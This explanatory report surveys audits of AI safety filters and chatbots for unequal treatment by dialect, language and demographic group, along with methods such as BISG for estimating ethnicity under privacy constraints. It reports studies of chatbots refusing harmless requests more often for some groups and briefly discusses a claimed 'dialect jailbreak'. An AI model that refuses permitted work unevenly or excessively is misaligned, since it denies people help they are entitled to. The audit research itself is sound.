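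A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to each standard prompt until the misspelled version was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured these distances with CLIP, a model that represents text as lists of numbers. If unfamiliarity alone explained the extra blocks, the misspelled prompts should have been blocked about as often as the dialect prompts.

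Typing errors matched to Chicano English lowered NSFW-T's false positive rate by 0.12 percentage points, while the dialect itself raised it by 28.17 points. One example, about a boy on a skateboard, scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English.

The control gives weaker evidence of dialect bias in the other two filters. LatentGuard's false positive rate rose by 4.29 points for African American English, but typing errors alone raised it by 3.09. The share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught fell by 4.60 points in Jamaican English, and typing errors account for 2.79 of those. Much of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to unusual text in general. Either way, the filters work less well for speakers of these dialects, though the remedy might differ.

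The experiment's weak point is its dialect text, which GPT-5.4 wrote and no native speakers checked. For Chicano English, where the largest gap appeared, the harmless prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different standard English prompts on the same topic. GPT-5.4 may have changed the content too much, or CLIP may handle the dialect badly. Kim and colleagues had another model translate the prompts back into standard English and found hardly any change in toxicity or meaning, which favours the second explanation. Even so, the 43.8% error rate is for a machine's imitation of Chicano English, and the rate for real speakers might be higher or lower.

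Kim and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining the type of model behind NSFW-T. When they trained it only on standard English, its false positive rates for the dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. The average difference fell to 5.2 points when dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the training data, and to 0.1 points at 1%, or roughly 40 prompts. It disappeared when the training data contained equal amounts of all six varieties.

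They also tried two remedies for a shortage of dialect examples. Showing the model equal numbers from each group in every round of training cut the 5.2 points to 3.0. A more elaborate method, which also concentrates on whichever group the model is handling worst, cut them to 2.9. Results varied too much between training runs for the difference between the two methods to be meaningful.

It's encouraging that so few examples helped so much, but the test was easy. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, and real dialect speakers vary far more. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the model could have learned to tell the collections apart.

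### Other languages

Kim and colleagues also translated their prompts into German and Arabic to test OpenAI's service. It missed 70.0% of the harmful prompts in English, 68.1% in standard German and 72.3% in standard Arabic, and its false positive rate stayed below 0.5% in all three. The gaps within a language could be larger, and an audit that lists only "German" and "Arabic" would not show them. The service missed 75.9% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, nearly eight points more than in standard German, and 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic.

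Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, compared filters in English and Farsi in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Three chatbots answered 30 questions that asylum seekers might ask, in each language. Three filters then scored each answer twice, once against a written policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi. The two scores from one filter, Glider, differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. For another filter, FlowJudge, this happened in at most 3.3% of cases.

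FlowJudge's scores were consistent but not necessarily accurate. On its five-point scale, it rated one chatbot's Farsi answers 1.18 points higher than a human reader did, and the English answers 0.43 points higher. The filter would therefore let more bad advice through to Farsi speakers. The only human reader was one of the researchers, and the study reports scores instead of error rates, so it's better evidence of inconsistency than of how often each filter is wrong.

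Most multilingual tests start with English texts and translate them. PolyGuardPrompts, for example, has about 29,000 prompts with answers in 17 languages. Translation makes the languages easy to compare, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses this dataset to check whether a non-Latin script by itself raises a text's score. But translated English insults aren't necessarily the insults that people use in Korean or Hindi. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, therefore generated texts directly in each of 13 language settings from local rules on AI. The texts include harmless questions that mention dangerous things for a good reason, which a filter that relies on alarming words will block. Five language models supplied the labels, and human raters agreed with them 81.6% of the time, so some apparent errors will be disagreements about the label.

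Auditors have good reason to test a filter in each language rather than assume it works best in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which concerns African languages, found that filters scored highest in English. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were easier to trick in English than in languages with little training data. That study tested trained refusals, and filters may behave differently.

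### Weaknesses of public datasets

A filter's developers may have trained it on the same public texts that an auditor uses to test it. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published the Civil Comments dataset. In the 2024 audit, Perspective's AUC was 97% on that dataset but only 70% to 83% on the other three. Amazon's filter also had an AUC of 97% on Civil Comments, and 73% to 79% on the others. Amazon doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether its filter was trained on those comments. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that longer texts are easier to judge, but OpenAI's AUC was 87% on both the long Civil Comments texts and the short HateXplain posts. Writing new test sentences reduces the risk that a filter was trained on the test data, but auditors then have to label them.

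The mix of texts in a public dataset also differs from real use. Half the Civil Comments texts in the audit were hateful, and at that proportion Perspective's error rates mean that about 96% of its blocks would be correct. If only 1% of messages were hateful, the same error rates would make about 20% of blocks correct. The mix can also differ between groups. Of the HateXplain sentences that Hartmann and colleagues used for swapping Muslim identity words, 97% were toxic, which left few harmless ones to test. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of models' refusals, adjusts for such differences because they can make raw rates misleading. Adjustment can't make up for topics that are missing from a dataset, such as requests for help with a CV, which are rare in collections of online comments.

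Besides the disagreements between raters described earlier, some labels are wrong. When Hartmann and colleagues reread their sample of false positives, they judged 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all.

The most important limitation of labelled datasets for testing fairness between users is that they usually record whom a text is about but not who wrote it. A gay man using a reclaimed slur about himself and a stranger using it to insult him can type the same sentence, and a filter that receives only the sentence must give both the same score. An auditor can show that the filter over-blocks sentences containing the slur, but would also need to know how often each group writes such sentences to find out whether the filter blocks a larger share of harmless messages from gay users than from straight users.

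## Testing whole chatbots with matched prompts

Unlike a filter that receives only a sentence, a chatbot often has clues about who the user is. The user may mention a religion, write in dialect or have a name on the account. To find out whether such clues change the answer, an auditor can pose as a user and send matched prompts, which make the same request and differ only in one sign of identity. This tests the whole system at once, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the prompt filter, the model's training or the filter on the answer.

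### Five steps and a shopping assistant

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) divides this kind of audit into five steps and tests them on Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app.

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to reach it. They typed every prompt into the mobile app by hand, using a new account, and cleared the chat history each time.
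2. Collect realistic requests. Real users are the best source, but they settled for 30 questions that Amazon had published, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?"
3. Vary the sign of identity. A program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists, rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then made every version less formal in three stages, by removing capital letters, removing punctuation and adding typing errors. With the standard English originals, this gave 720 prompts.
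4. Send the prompts and decide what a good answer is. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked the information, and as incorrect if it got the facts wrong or ignored the product in question.
5. Compare the answers across dialects.

Rufus was unsure more often when questions were in Indian or Singaporean English than in standard English. It was incorrect more often in those two dialects and in African American English. Typing errors made the gaps larger.

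Much of the problem came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). In 25 of 36 such questions about a specific product, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. When the same questions included the verb, it got only 6 of 108 wrong. Amazon could probably train Rufus to handle this, but nobody would have known what to fix from the average error rates alone.

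None of these failures is a safety refusal, but the procedure also works for refusals if the auditor changes the definition in step 4. The hardest part is making sure that the prompts match. Harvey and colleagues looked at tweets in African American English that earlier studies had paired with standard English versions written by paid workers. The workers had often cleaned up the language, and in more than 10% of pairs the original tweet contained more swear words than the standard English version. A model that reacts to swearing would therefore seem to be reacting to the dialect.

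### Choosing a sign of identity

An auditor can signal a user's identity in at least four ways, and each has its own complications.

| Sign | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | "I'm a Black man" | People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot like this |
| Name | Emily or Fatima | A name can suggest religion, nationality, class and age all at once |
| Dialect | "This jacket machine washable?" | The request may also become harder for the model to understand |
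| Stored profile | A fact the chatbot remembers from an earlier chat | Outsiders can't see exactly what the model receives |

Names are convenient because people give them without thinking when they ask for help with a CV or an email. OpenAI has used them in a study of ChatGPT. Stored profiles may matter more as chatbots remember more, since a detail mentioned once could affect every later answer. An auditor can imitate a stored profile by adding a biography to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. But the real product may store and phrase such details differently.

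The term used for a group can change an audit's result. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) told seven models to play various roles and counted how often they refused to answer. Gemma-7b, a small Google model, refused 28.73% of the time when playing a "black person" and 3.00% when playing an "african-american person". The roles described the model, not the user, so these figures are weak evidence of how it treats Black users. But they suggest that the results of an audit with only one phrase per group may reflect the wording rather than the group.

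Luz de Araujo and Roth also gave the models 30 versions of a neutral role, such as "helpful assistant", and measured how much the results varied. An auditor testing the effect of user identity could do the same with neutral introductions. If refusal rates vary by five percentage points among these introductions, a five-point gap between two groups is weak evidence that the model treats them differently.

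### Invented users of GPT-3.5

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) was an early large test of refusals. In June 2024 the researchers sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with an invented user's five-sentence introduction, followed by a sensitive request. The researchers had first tried the requests on 22 invented users and kept only those that the model refused for some and answered for others.

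The clearest results were political. When the user asked for a right-wing argument or policy, the model refused 44% of the time if the introduction was conservative and 76% if it was liberal. For left-wing requests, it refused 68% of the time after a conservative introduction and 40% after a liberal one. The model was therefore more likely to refuse when users asked for views they probably didn't share. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, 5 to 10 percentage points more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, depending on the type of request.

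The model also refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups, when they asked for dangerous or illegal information. These results are weaker because refusals of such requests also differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, so something in the introductions other than ethnicity was affecting the model. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between sets. GPT-3.5 had written only five introductions for each group, and the women's tended to mention their gender, unlike the men's.

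It's also unclear who was worse off. The model was wrong to answer the men if the request breaks the provider's rules, and wrong to refuse the women if the request is harmless.

### One word in a biography

The introductions in that study stated or strongly implied who the user was. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked whether a model reacts differently when only dialect shows the user's identity. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and sent them to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. Before each opening came an instruction, which had six versions. Three included a biography describing the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. The other three had no biography and were in plain English, African American English or Singlish, the informal English of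 Singapore. The Wikipedia text was the same in all six versions.

This produced more than 24,000 responses. Qwen never refused, so all the study's findings about refusals come from Gemma. After adjusting for the difficulty of each prompt, Haq and Saldías estimated that Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than to refuse one who said he was White. The table gives the unadjusted counts, out of 2,201 prompts per version.

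| Instruction | Biography | Open refusals | Soft refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | Yes | 7 | 630 | 637 (28.9%) |
| Stated White identity | Yes | 15 | 440 | 455 (20.7%) |
| Stated Singaporean identity | Yes | 6 | 408 | 414 (18.8%) |
| African American English | No | 3 | 116 | 119 (5.4%) |
| Plain English | No | 5 | 95 | 100 (4.5%) |
| Singlish | No | 2 | 16 | 18 (0.8%) |

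Haq and Saldías conclude that naming a minority identity triggers Gemma's safety training and that writing in dialect bypasses it, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". Their counts don't support either claim very well.

Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were explicit refusals. The researchers identified refusals by searching for a list of phrases that included "provide the full prompt", "please provide" and "I don't understand". Gemma may have used such phrases because the task was unclear. One prompt, "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", breaks off mid-sentence, and the instruction asked for a one-sentence "response" without saying that Gemma should finish the sentence.

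Two people checked 504 responses by hand and agreed that every response the search had flagged failed to do the task. Such a failure isn't necessarily a safety refusal, however. The 38 open refusals are better evidence of the effect of safety training. More of them went to the stated White identity than to the stated Black one, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

Haq and Saldías reply that the sentence fragments were the same for everyone, so if Gemma were merely confused, it should have been equally confused with every user. That's a fair argument that the biography made a difference, but it doesn't show that the difference came from safety training. A personal introduction might, for instance, make a model chattier and more inclined to ask questions. Gemma ended one answer to the user described as Black by wishing him luck with his sales work. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5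 also became more conversational when users introduced themselves, and that it used fewer stock refusal phrases without refusing less overall.

The dialect result comes from comparing two prompts that differ in more than dialect. The prompt in African American English also leaves out the biography that states a Black identity. Comparing it with the plain English prompt, which had no biography either, isolates the effect of the dialect. Gemma gave 116 soft refusals to African American English and 95 to plain English, so this dialect didn't reduce refusals, and the small increase may be chance. Most of the drop from 637 to 119 probably came from removing the biography, since even the prompt with a White biography got more than four times as many refusals as plain English.

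Singlish is different, with only 16 soft refusals. Gemma did respond to more of those prompts, but the result depends on one sentence of Singlish that the researchers wrote with a language model's help and checked against linguistic descriptions. A different sentence might have had a different effect. A better test would include a biography that doesn't mention race, dialect prompts with a biography, and several wordings of each.

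The comparison between the stated identities still holds, because those prompts differ by only one word. Changing "White" to "Black" led Gemma to leave 182 more of the 2,201 requests unfinished, or about 8%. Whatever the cause, those users would have had to write again to get an answer. But the result comes from one fairly small model and one wording. It also isn't a general penalty for minorities, because Gemma refused the stated Singaporean user slightly less often than the White one.

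### When nobody gets a refusal

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 ordinary requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They sent each request once with each of eight stated identities, which combined younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any of the 480 prompts.

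This doesn't contradict the Gemma result, because the requests were different. Career advice is harmless, and each prompt was a complete request that specified the exact layout of the answer. A user's identity is most likely to matter when a model is already close to refusing or misunderstanding, which is why Li and colleagues kept only requests with mixed results. Such borderline requests are good for discovering whether identity has any effect, but they exaggerate how often ordinary users will encounter it. Everyday requests reflect that frequency more realistically but can easily miss a real difference. If a model refused 5% of one group's requests, an auditor who sent only 30 would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no refusals.

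Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also compared the tone of the answers. GPT-4 used words like "might" and "perhaps" more often with younger men than with older US-born women, and Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men. These findings could easily be noise. The researchers compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of the two models, and didn't correct for making so many comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 11 of the 224 comparisons would look significant even if identity made no difference. The researchers describe the results as hypotheses for others to test.

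Both models were already old when the study ran in the winter of 2025–26, but the result is still useful. The two models, from different companies, gave career advice to every kind of user they were tested with. An auditor should include plain requests like the ones for career advice as a baseline.

### Refusals that depend on the subject

Matched prompts can also vary the subject group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote each of 800 requests for demeaning or hostile text about 41 different groups, which gave 32,800 prompts. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For these requests a refusal is the right response, and an answer is under-blocking.

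All the models protected some groups better than others. They refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and Mexicans were always among the three most protected nationalities. The models complied more often with requests about Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. They also complied more often with requests about men and women than with requests about transgender people, except for GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender. In one example, a model refused to write stereotypes about Mexican people but listed some about French people.

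People often belong to several groups at once, so Khorramrouz and Levy also tested combinations of groups. When they combined a well-protected group with a less protected one, the refusal rate was usually closer to that of the well-protected group. For example, adding a transgender identity to a nationality with few refusals often raised the rate considerably. An audit that tests only single groups would miss these effects.

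This pattern is partly the reverse of what Hartmann and colleagues found in commercial filters, which often missed hateful texts about disabled, Asian and Latinx people. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different groups, texts and systems. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write an insult about Mexicans even though a filter used alongside it fails to detect one.

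If the provider's rules ban demeaning text about any nationality, a chatbot that protects Muslims better than the French is producing false negatives in its answers about French people. The provider should fix these without weakening protection for anyone else. One could argue that the difference is fair because hostile text does more damage to people who already face discrimination or violence. That argument justifies spending more effort on some groups, but not writing the forbidden text about the others.

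High refusal rates may also have a drawback that this study couldn't measure, because it included no harmless requests. A model that refuses to mock Muslims may only be reacting to the word "Muslim", as some filters do, in which case it would also refuse some harmless questions about Islam. An auditor should therefore also test harmless requests that mention the same groups.

The size of the gaps is uncertain too. A search for stock phrases identified about 72% of the responses as refusals, and each model then classified its own remaining answers as refusals, partial refusals or compliance. This self-classification worked well for clear refusals, but its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was only about 55% out of a possible 100% for partial refusals and for compliance. The models often labelled an answer a partial refusal when people judged it fully compliant, so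 partial refusals are a poor basis for comparing groups, and the models may look safer than they were.

### Simulated users and real ones

All these studies use invented users, so they show how a system reacts to certain signs of group membership, but not how it treats the people who use those signs. Harvey and colleagues make this distinction for dialect. If volunteers from Singapore write the prompts, a gap in quality is evidence of bias against Singaporeans, but if a program writes them, it is only evidence of bias against text that resembles Singaporean English.

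Generated dialect can contain too many dialect features or too few. Language models tend to exaggerate dialect, so Harvey and colleagues advise against using them to generate it, and the dialect prompts of Kim and colleagues may have the same problem. Multi-VALUE follows linguists' rules, but it mainly changes grammar and leaves most vocabulary alone. It sometimes added so many Appalachian features that the researchers had to discard the prompt and generate another. For Chicano English it often changed nothing, so some of the prompts were identical to the standard ones. A finding of "no difference" for Chicano English may therefore be partly due to these identical prompts.

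The best solution is to ask speakers of each dialect to write the prompts themselves. This costs more, and the prompts no longer match exactly because people phrase requests in their own way. An auditor could instead use generated prompts to find possible problems, then ask a smaller number of speakers whether they run into the same problems.

Stated identities are also artificial because people don't usually tell a chatbot their race before asking it to finish a sentence about anarchism. A model might react to the oddness of an irrelevant introduction as much as to the group it names. An auditor can check this with introductions that are just as irrelevant but name no group. When people do mention their race, there is often a reason, such as a question about skin care or discrimination at work, and a good answer may have to take their race into account. An auditor can test these requests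 too, but identical answers are no longer the goal, so someone has to judge whether a different answer is a better one.

All the studies in this section also looked at a single request and its answer, or at most an introduction followed by a request. If a chatbot asks for the full prompt, the user can supply it and may lose only a few seconds, but a user who gets an open refusal may give up. Counting both as refusals hides this difference. It would be more informative to continue the conversation for a few turns, using the same follow-up messages for every group, and record how many turns each simulated user needs and whether the task gets done. A longer conversation also gives the system more signs of identity to react to, so a small gap in the first answer might grow.

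Finally, audits often test a different system from the one people use. Li et al. and Amiri-Margavi et al. queried models through an API, and Haq and Saldías ran theirs locally. These methods let researchers send thousands of prompts, but they can leave out the company's system prompt, the memory, and some of the filters and account monitoring that surround a chatbot. A model may look fair through the API when the product isn't, or the reverse.

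As a compromise, Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Rufus using a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and instructions that somebody had posted online as Rufus's own. On more than 90% of prompts, the copy matched the real assistant on whether the answer was unsure, but two chatbots that are rarely unsure will match most of the time anyway. The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were correct. They also warn against using a copy to judge anything that would be affected by safeguards it lacks, which rules out most of what an auditor of safety systems wants to know. Typing prompts into the app by hand is slow, but it tests the safeguards that users encounter.

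## Which demographic attributes can be measured

Matched prompts need no information about real users, because the auditor chooses the signs of identity they contain. To compare how a filter treats real groups of users, someone has to link blocked messages to those groups, at least well enough to calculate a blocking rate for each.

### Five ways to learn a user's group

The most direct way to measure a demographic attribute is to ask users about it. People can describe themselves in their own terms, and an auditor can learn about attributes that nobody could reliably guess, such as a disability. But most people don't answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's voluntary survey of US members covers the ethnicity of about 6% of them. Those members also differ systematically from the rest. When LinkedIn tried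 to correct for this statistically, it got the direction of a disparity right but not its size. Asking also leaves the company with a list of sensitive facts, unless it arranges never to see the answers.

Account records often already include a user's age, country, language setting and name. Auditors can use these without asking users for more information, though users may not expect this use. The records leave out people who chat without logging in or who reach the model through another company's app, and many entries are false or blank. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta.

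When a record doesn't show someone's group, a company can estimate it from a proxy such as a surname or postcode. This covers almost everyone whose name or address the company holds, including people who would ignore a survey. It works badly for people whose names don't fit the usual pattern, for instance because they were adopted or took a spouse's surname. Some people also change their names to avoid discrimination. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) mentions a survey in which 19% of job applicants had done so. Estimation also means guessing something that users may have chosen not to disclose.

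A program can also infer attributes from what people write. This makes sense for dialect, which is a property of the text. For most other attributes, it identifies only people who mention them or write in a stereotypical way. It can also make the audit circular. If a program identifies gay users by looking for messages that say "I'm gay", and the filter tends to wrongly flag messages containing the word "gay", the auditor will find a high false positive rate for "gay users". But that rate is weak evidence of how the filter treats gay users who never mention their sexuality. This method also seriously intrudes on privacy, because the program has to search private conversations for personal details.

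Finally, an auditor can recruit volunteers who report their demographic groups and share their past chats. An outsider can do this without the provider's help, and the messages are real. But people who agree to share their chats may differ from other users, and they may first delete embarrassing or sensitive chats, which a filter is more likely to block. The chats show refusals but not hidden flags or filter scores. They also contain details about friends, colleagues and relatives who have not agreed to take part.

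### What works for each attribute

| Attribute | Best available route | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Date of birth on the account, or asking | Fairly well for adults; children may enter a false date |
| Sex and gender | Asking; first names for comparing men with women | Names work well if they are common and mostly given to one sex, but don't identify transgender or non-binary people |
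| Ethnicity | Asking; in the US, surname and address | Estimates are useful for group averages but often wrong about individuals |
| Language and dialect | The messages themselves | Language is easy to identify in all but short or mixed messages; dialect is much harder |
| Country | Account settings and internet address | Usually right about where someone is, but not about where they come from |
| Religion | Asking | No defensible way to guess |
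| Disability | Asking | No defensible way to guess |
| Sexual orientation | Asking | No defensible way to guess |
| Education and income | Asking; neighbourhood averages as a rough substitute | Averages say little about any one resident |

Most of these judgements come from experience outside chatbots. An auditor who relies on a proxy should therefore test it first on users who have stated their group.

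Self-reported age can be unreliable because teenagers, whose age matters most to a safety system, have the strongest reason to misstate it. Some providers now predict age from behaviour, but these predictions can also be wrong.

Auditors can sometimes use first names to test for differences in treatment by gender or ethnicity without finding out any user's gender or ethnicity. Eloundou and colleagues, at OpenAI, took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They compared names typical of men and women, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. The quality of the answers didn't differ significantly between groups, and answers that reinforced a harmful gender stereotype appeared in less than 0.1% of the pairs of answers compared. Like any test with matched prompts, this one misses differences in how groups write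 and what they ask about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. It also covered only two genders and four ethnic groups.

Names are an unreliable guide to religion. A name like Fatima suggests a Muslim family, but it doesn't show whether Fatima herself is religious, and a convert to Islam called Emily would be put in the wrong group. The US census doesn't ask about religion, so its data can't be used to check such guesses. Guessing disability or sexual orientation is worse, because the program would have to rely on stereotypes or on remarks made in confidence. A leaked list of guesses could also endanger people in countries that punish homosexuality, even if the guesses were wrong.

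Spelling and vocabulary can mislead an auditor about a user's education, since a professor writing in her third language could look less educated than a native-speaking teenager. A neighbourhood's average income may differ widely from the income of a user who lives there. An auditor comparing groups of users has to ask people about their education, income, religion, disability and sexual orientation, or leave those attributes out. The auditor can still test how the system handles messages *about* disabled or gay people.

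### Estimating ethnicity from surname and address

In the US, the usual proxy for ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. US regulators later used it in cases against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, because lenders generally may not ask borrowers about ethnicity except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Critics questioned whether the estimates were good enough for cases with such large consequences.

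The method combines two facts about a person, a surname *s* and an area *g*, to estimate the probability that the person belongs to group *r*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

The first term, P(*r* | *s*), is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*. The second, P(*g* | *r*), is the share of group *r* that lives in area *g*. Both come from census tables. Here is an invented example with three groups.

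| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share of people with this surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2. Share of the national group living in this area | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3. Row 1 × row 2, in millionths | 50 | 120 | 30 |
| 4. Row 3 ÷ total of 200 | 25% | 60% | 15% |

Based on the surname alone, the person is probably White, but adding the address makes Black the most likely group. Row 2 uses the share of each group that lives in the area, rather than the area's ethnic mix, because the surname table already reflects the size of each group and using the mix would count it twice.

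When race or ethnicity is estimated from a person's surname and address, the address can outweigh the surname. Most Americans with the surname Washington are Black, but *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up person named Washington with a Puerto Rican postcode a 90.5% probability of being Hispanic and an 8.4% probability of being Black.

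The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within an ethnic group, which isn't quite true. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that Asian Americans called Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown, and Xin and colleagues note that relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The estimates are also less accurate for younger people. The method can only return the census's categories. The version LinkedIn uses has six, with none for people of Middle Eastern descent. The US government added that category to its standard in 2024, but federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it.

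In the example, someone who had to choose one group would choose Black and be wrong 40% of the time. It's usually better to keep the probabilities. The person then counts as 0.60 of a Black user, 0.25 of a White user and 0.15 of a Hispanic user, and the estimated rate for a group is:

Σ(probability of belonging to the group × outcome) ÷ Σ(probability of belonging to the group)

For a false positive rate, the calculation includes only harmless messages, and the outcome is 1 if the filter blocked the message and 0 if it didn't. Errors in the probabilities can shrink or exaggerate a disparity.

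This method often can't be used outside the US because it needs a table of surnames by ethnicity and an agreed list of groups. Osoba and colleagues describe how the relevant divisions vary across Europe, where migration status, religion, Roma descent or African descent may matter most depending on the country. An American list of six groups would miss much of this. People in France or Germany would first have to agree on what to measure, so a better formula wouldn't solve the problem for an auditor there.

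A further problem with chatbots is that many accounts have no postal address. Subscribers may have given a billing address, but they aren't typical of all users. An IP address shows only a rough location. When LinkedIn compared estimates with its survey answers, dropping location made the estimates slightly better overall but worse for smaller groups, and adding first names to the usual method hardly helped. Average accuracy could therefore look fine while the estimates failed for the groups that an audit is meant to check. A provider could search conversations for names and addresses, such as those in the mosque volunteer's CV, but users also paste in the CVs of their children, clients and job applicants.

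### Airbnb's perceived race

Three large companies have measured disparities between ethnic groups without keeping an ethnic label on each user's account.

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in the US in 2020 to see whether guests of different perceived races are equally successful at booking. The first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 (Fortune, 2022). Perceived race was judged from each guest's first name and profile photo. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, an outside partner makes this judgement, and Airbnb encrypts the data that the two exchange.

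Airbnb also makes the tables less specific, so that each combination of details fits a group of at least *k* people. This is called k-anonymity. But if everyone in a group shares the same sensitive detail, anyone who knows that a guest is in the group knows the detail too. Airbnb therefore adds a rule called p-sensitivity, which requires at least *p* different values of the sensitive detail in each group.

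Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that the share of bookings that succeeded rose from 91.4% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2023 for guests perceived as Black, and from 94.1% to 96.2% for guests perceived as White. The gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. But failed bookings were 46% more common for guests perceived as Black in 2021 and still 37% more common in 2023. Airbnb credits the improvement partly to its own changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval. This is plausible, but there was no comparison group without the changes.

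The project seems to be continuing. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) describes it in the present tense, though the latest figures are for 2023.

Perceived race is the right attribute to measure when studying discrimination on Airbnb, because a host who discriminates is reacting to a name and a face. A text filter has no access to the user's photo, so if it treats Black users differently, it must be responding to something else, such as a name, a dialect or a topic. Judging race from photos would therefore add little except another source of error.

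### Meta's advertisements and Instagram survey

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had two programmes. One, the Variance Reduction System, came out of a 2022 settlement with the US government over discrimination in housing advertisements. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares their estimated ethnic mix with that of everyone the advertiser wanted to reach. If the two differ, it adjusts who sees the ad next. Meta uses BISG for the estimates and adds differential privacy, random noise that makes it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*).

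Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to job and credit ads by October. An outside reviewer confirmed in two reports that year that the system met the agreed targets. In July 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) described it as still in use. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It's unclear whether Meta has kept the system since then.

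The other programme is more useful as a model for chatbots. In Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022), the company announced a survey that asked US Instagram users one voluntary question about their ethnicity. Meta designed it so that no single organisation would know both who had answered and what they had said:

1. An outside survey company collects each answer under a random number. It doesn't know whose account the number belongs to.
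2. The survey company splits each answer into meaningless fragments and gives them to several outside institutions, including three universities. It deletes the original answers within 30 days.
3. Meta, which knows who answered but not what they said, encrypts a result for each person, such as a model's score, and sends it to the institutions under the same random number.
4. The institutions jointly add up the results for one ethnic group, add some noise and return the total. Meta learns only that number.

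Suppose the survey company records 1 for a respondent who is Black and 0 for one who is not. It could split a 1 into 17, −42 and 26, which add up to 1, and send one number to each of the three universities. No university could tell from its number alone whether the respondent is Black. If each university adds up its numbers for all respondents, the sum of the three totals is the number of Black respondents. Adding up a model's scores for the Black respondents requires more complex cryptography.

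Meta doesn't appear to have published any results from the survey or said whether it is still running. Axios (2025) reported in January that Roy Austin, who had built Meta's civil rights team and helped announce both programmes, was leaving the company.

### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

Osoba and colleagues describe in detail a system that LinkedIn was operating in June 2026. It combines BISG with the answers of the 6% who took the survey. Two teams inside the company run it together, one holding the ethnicity data and the other the results of the product under test.

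1. The ethnicity team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be certain what a particular member said. It combines the altered answers with the BISG estimates and slightly lowers every probability above 82.5%, because a near-certain value could reveal that a member had answered the survey.
2. Each team scrambles the member IDs with its own secret key, then with the other team's. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The teams can match the rows without reading the IDs, which they then delete.
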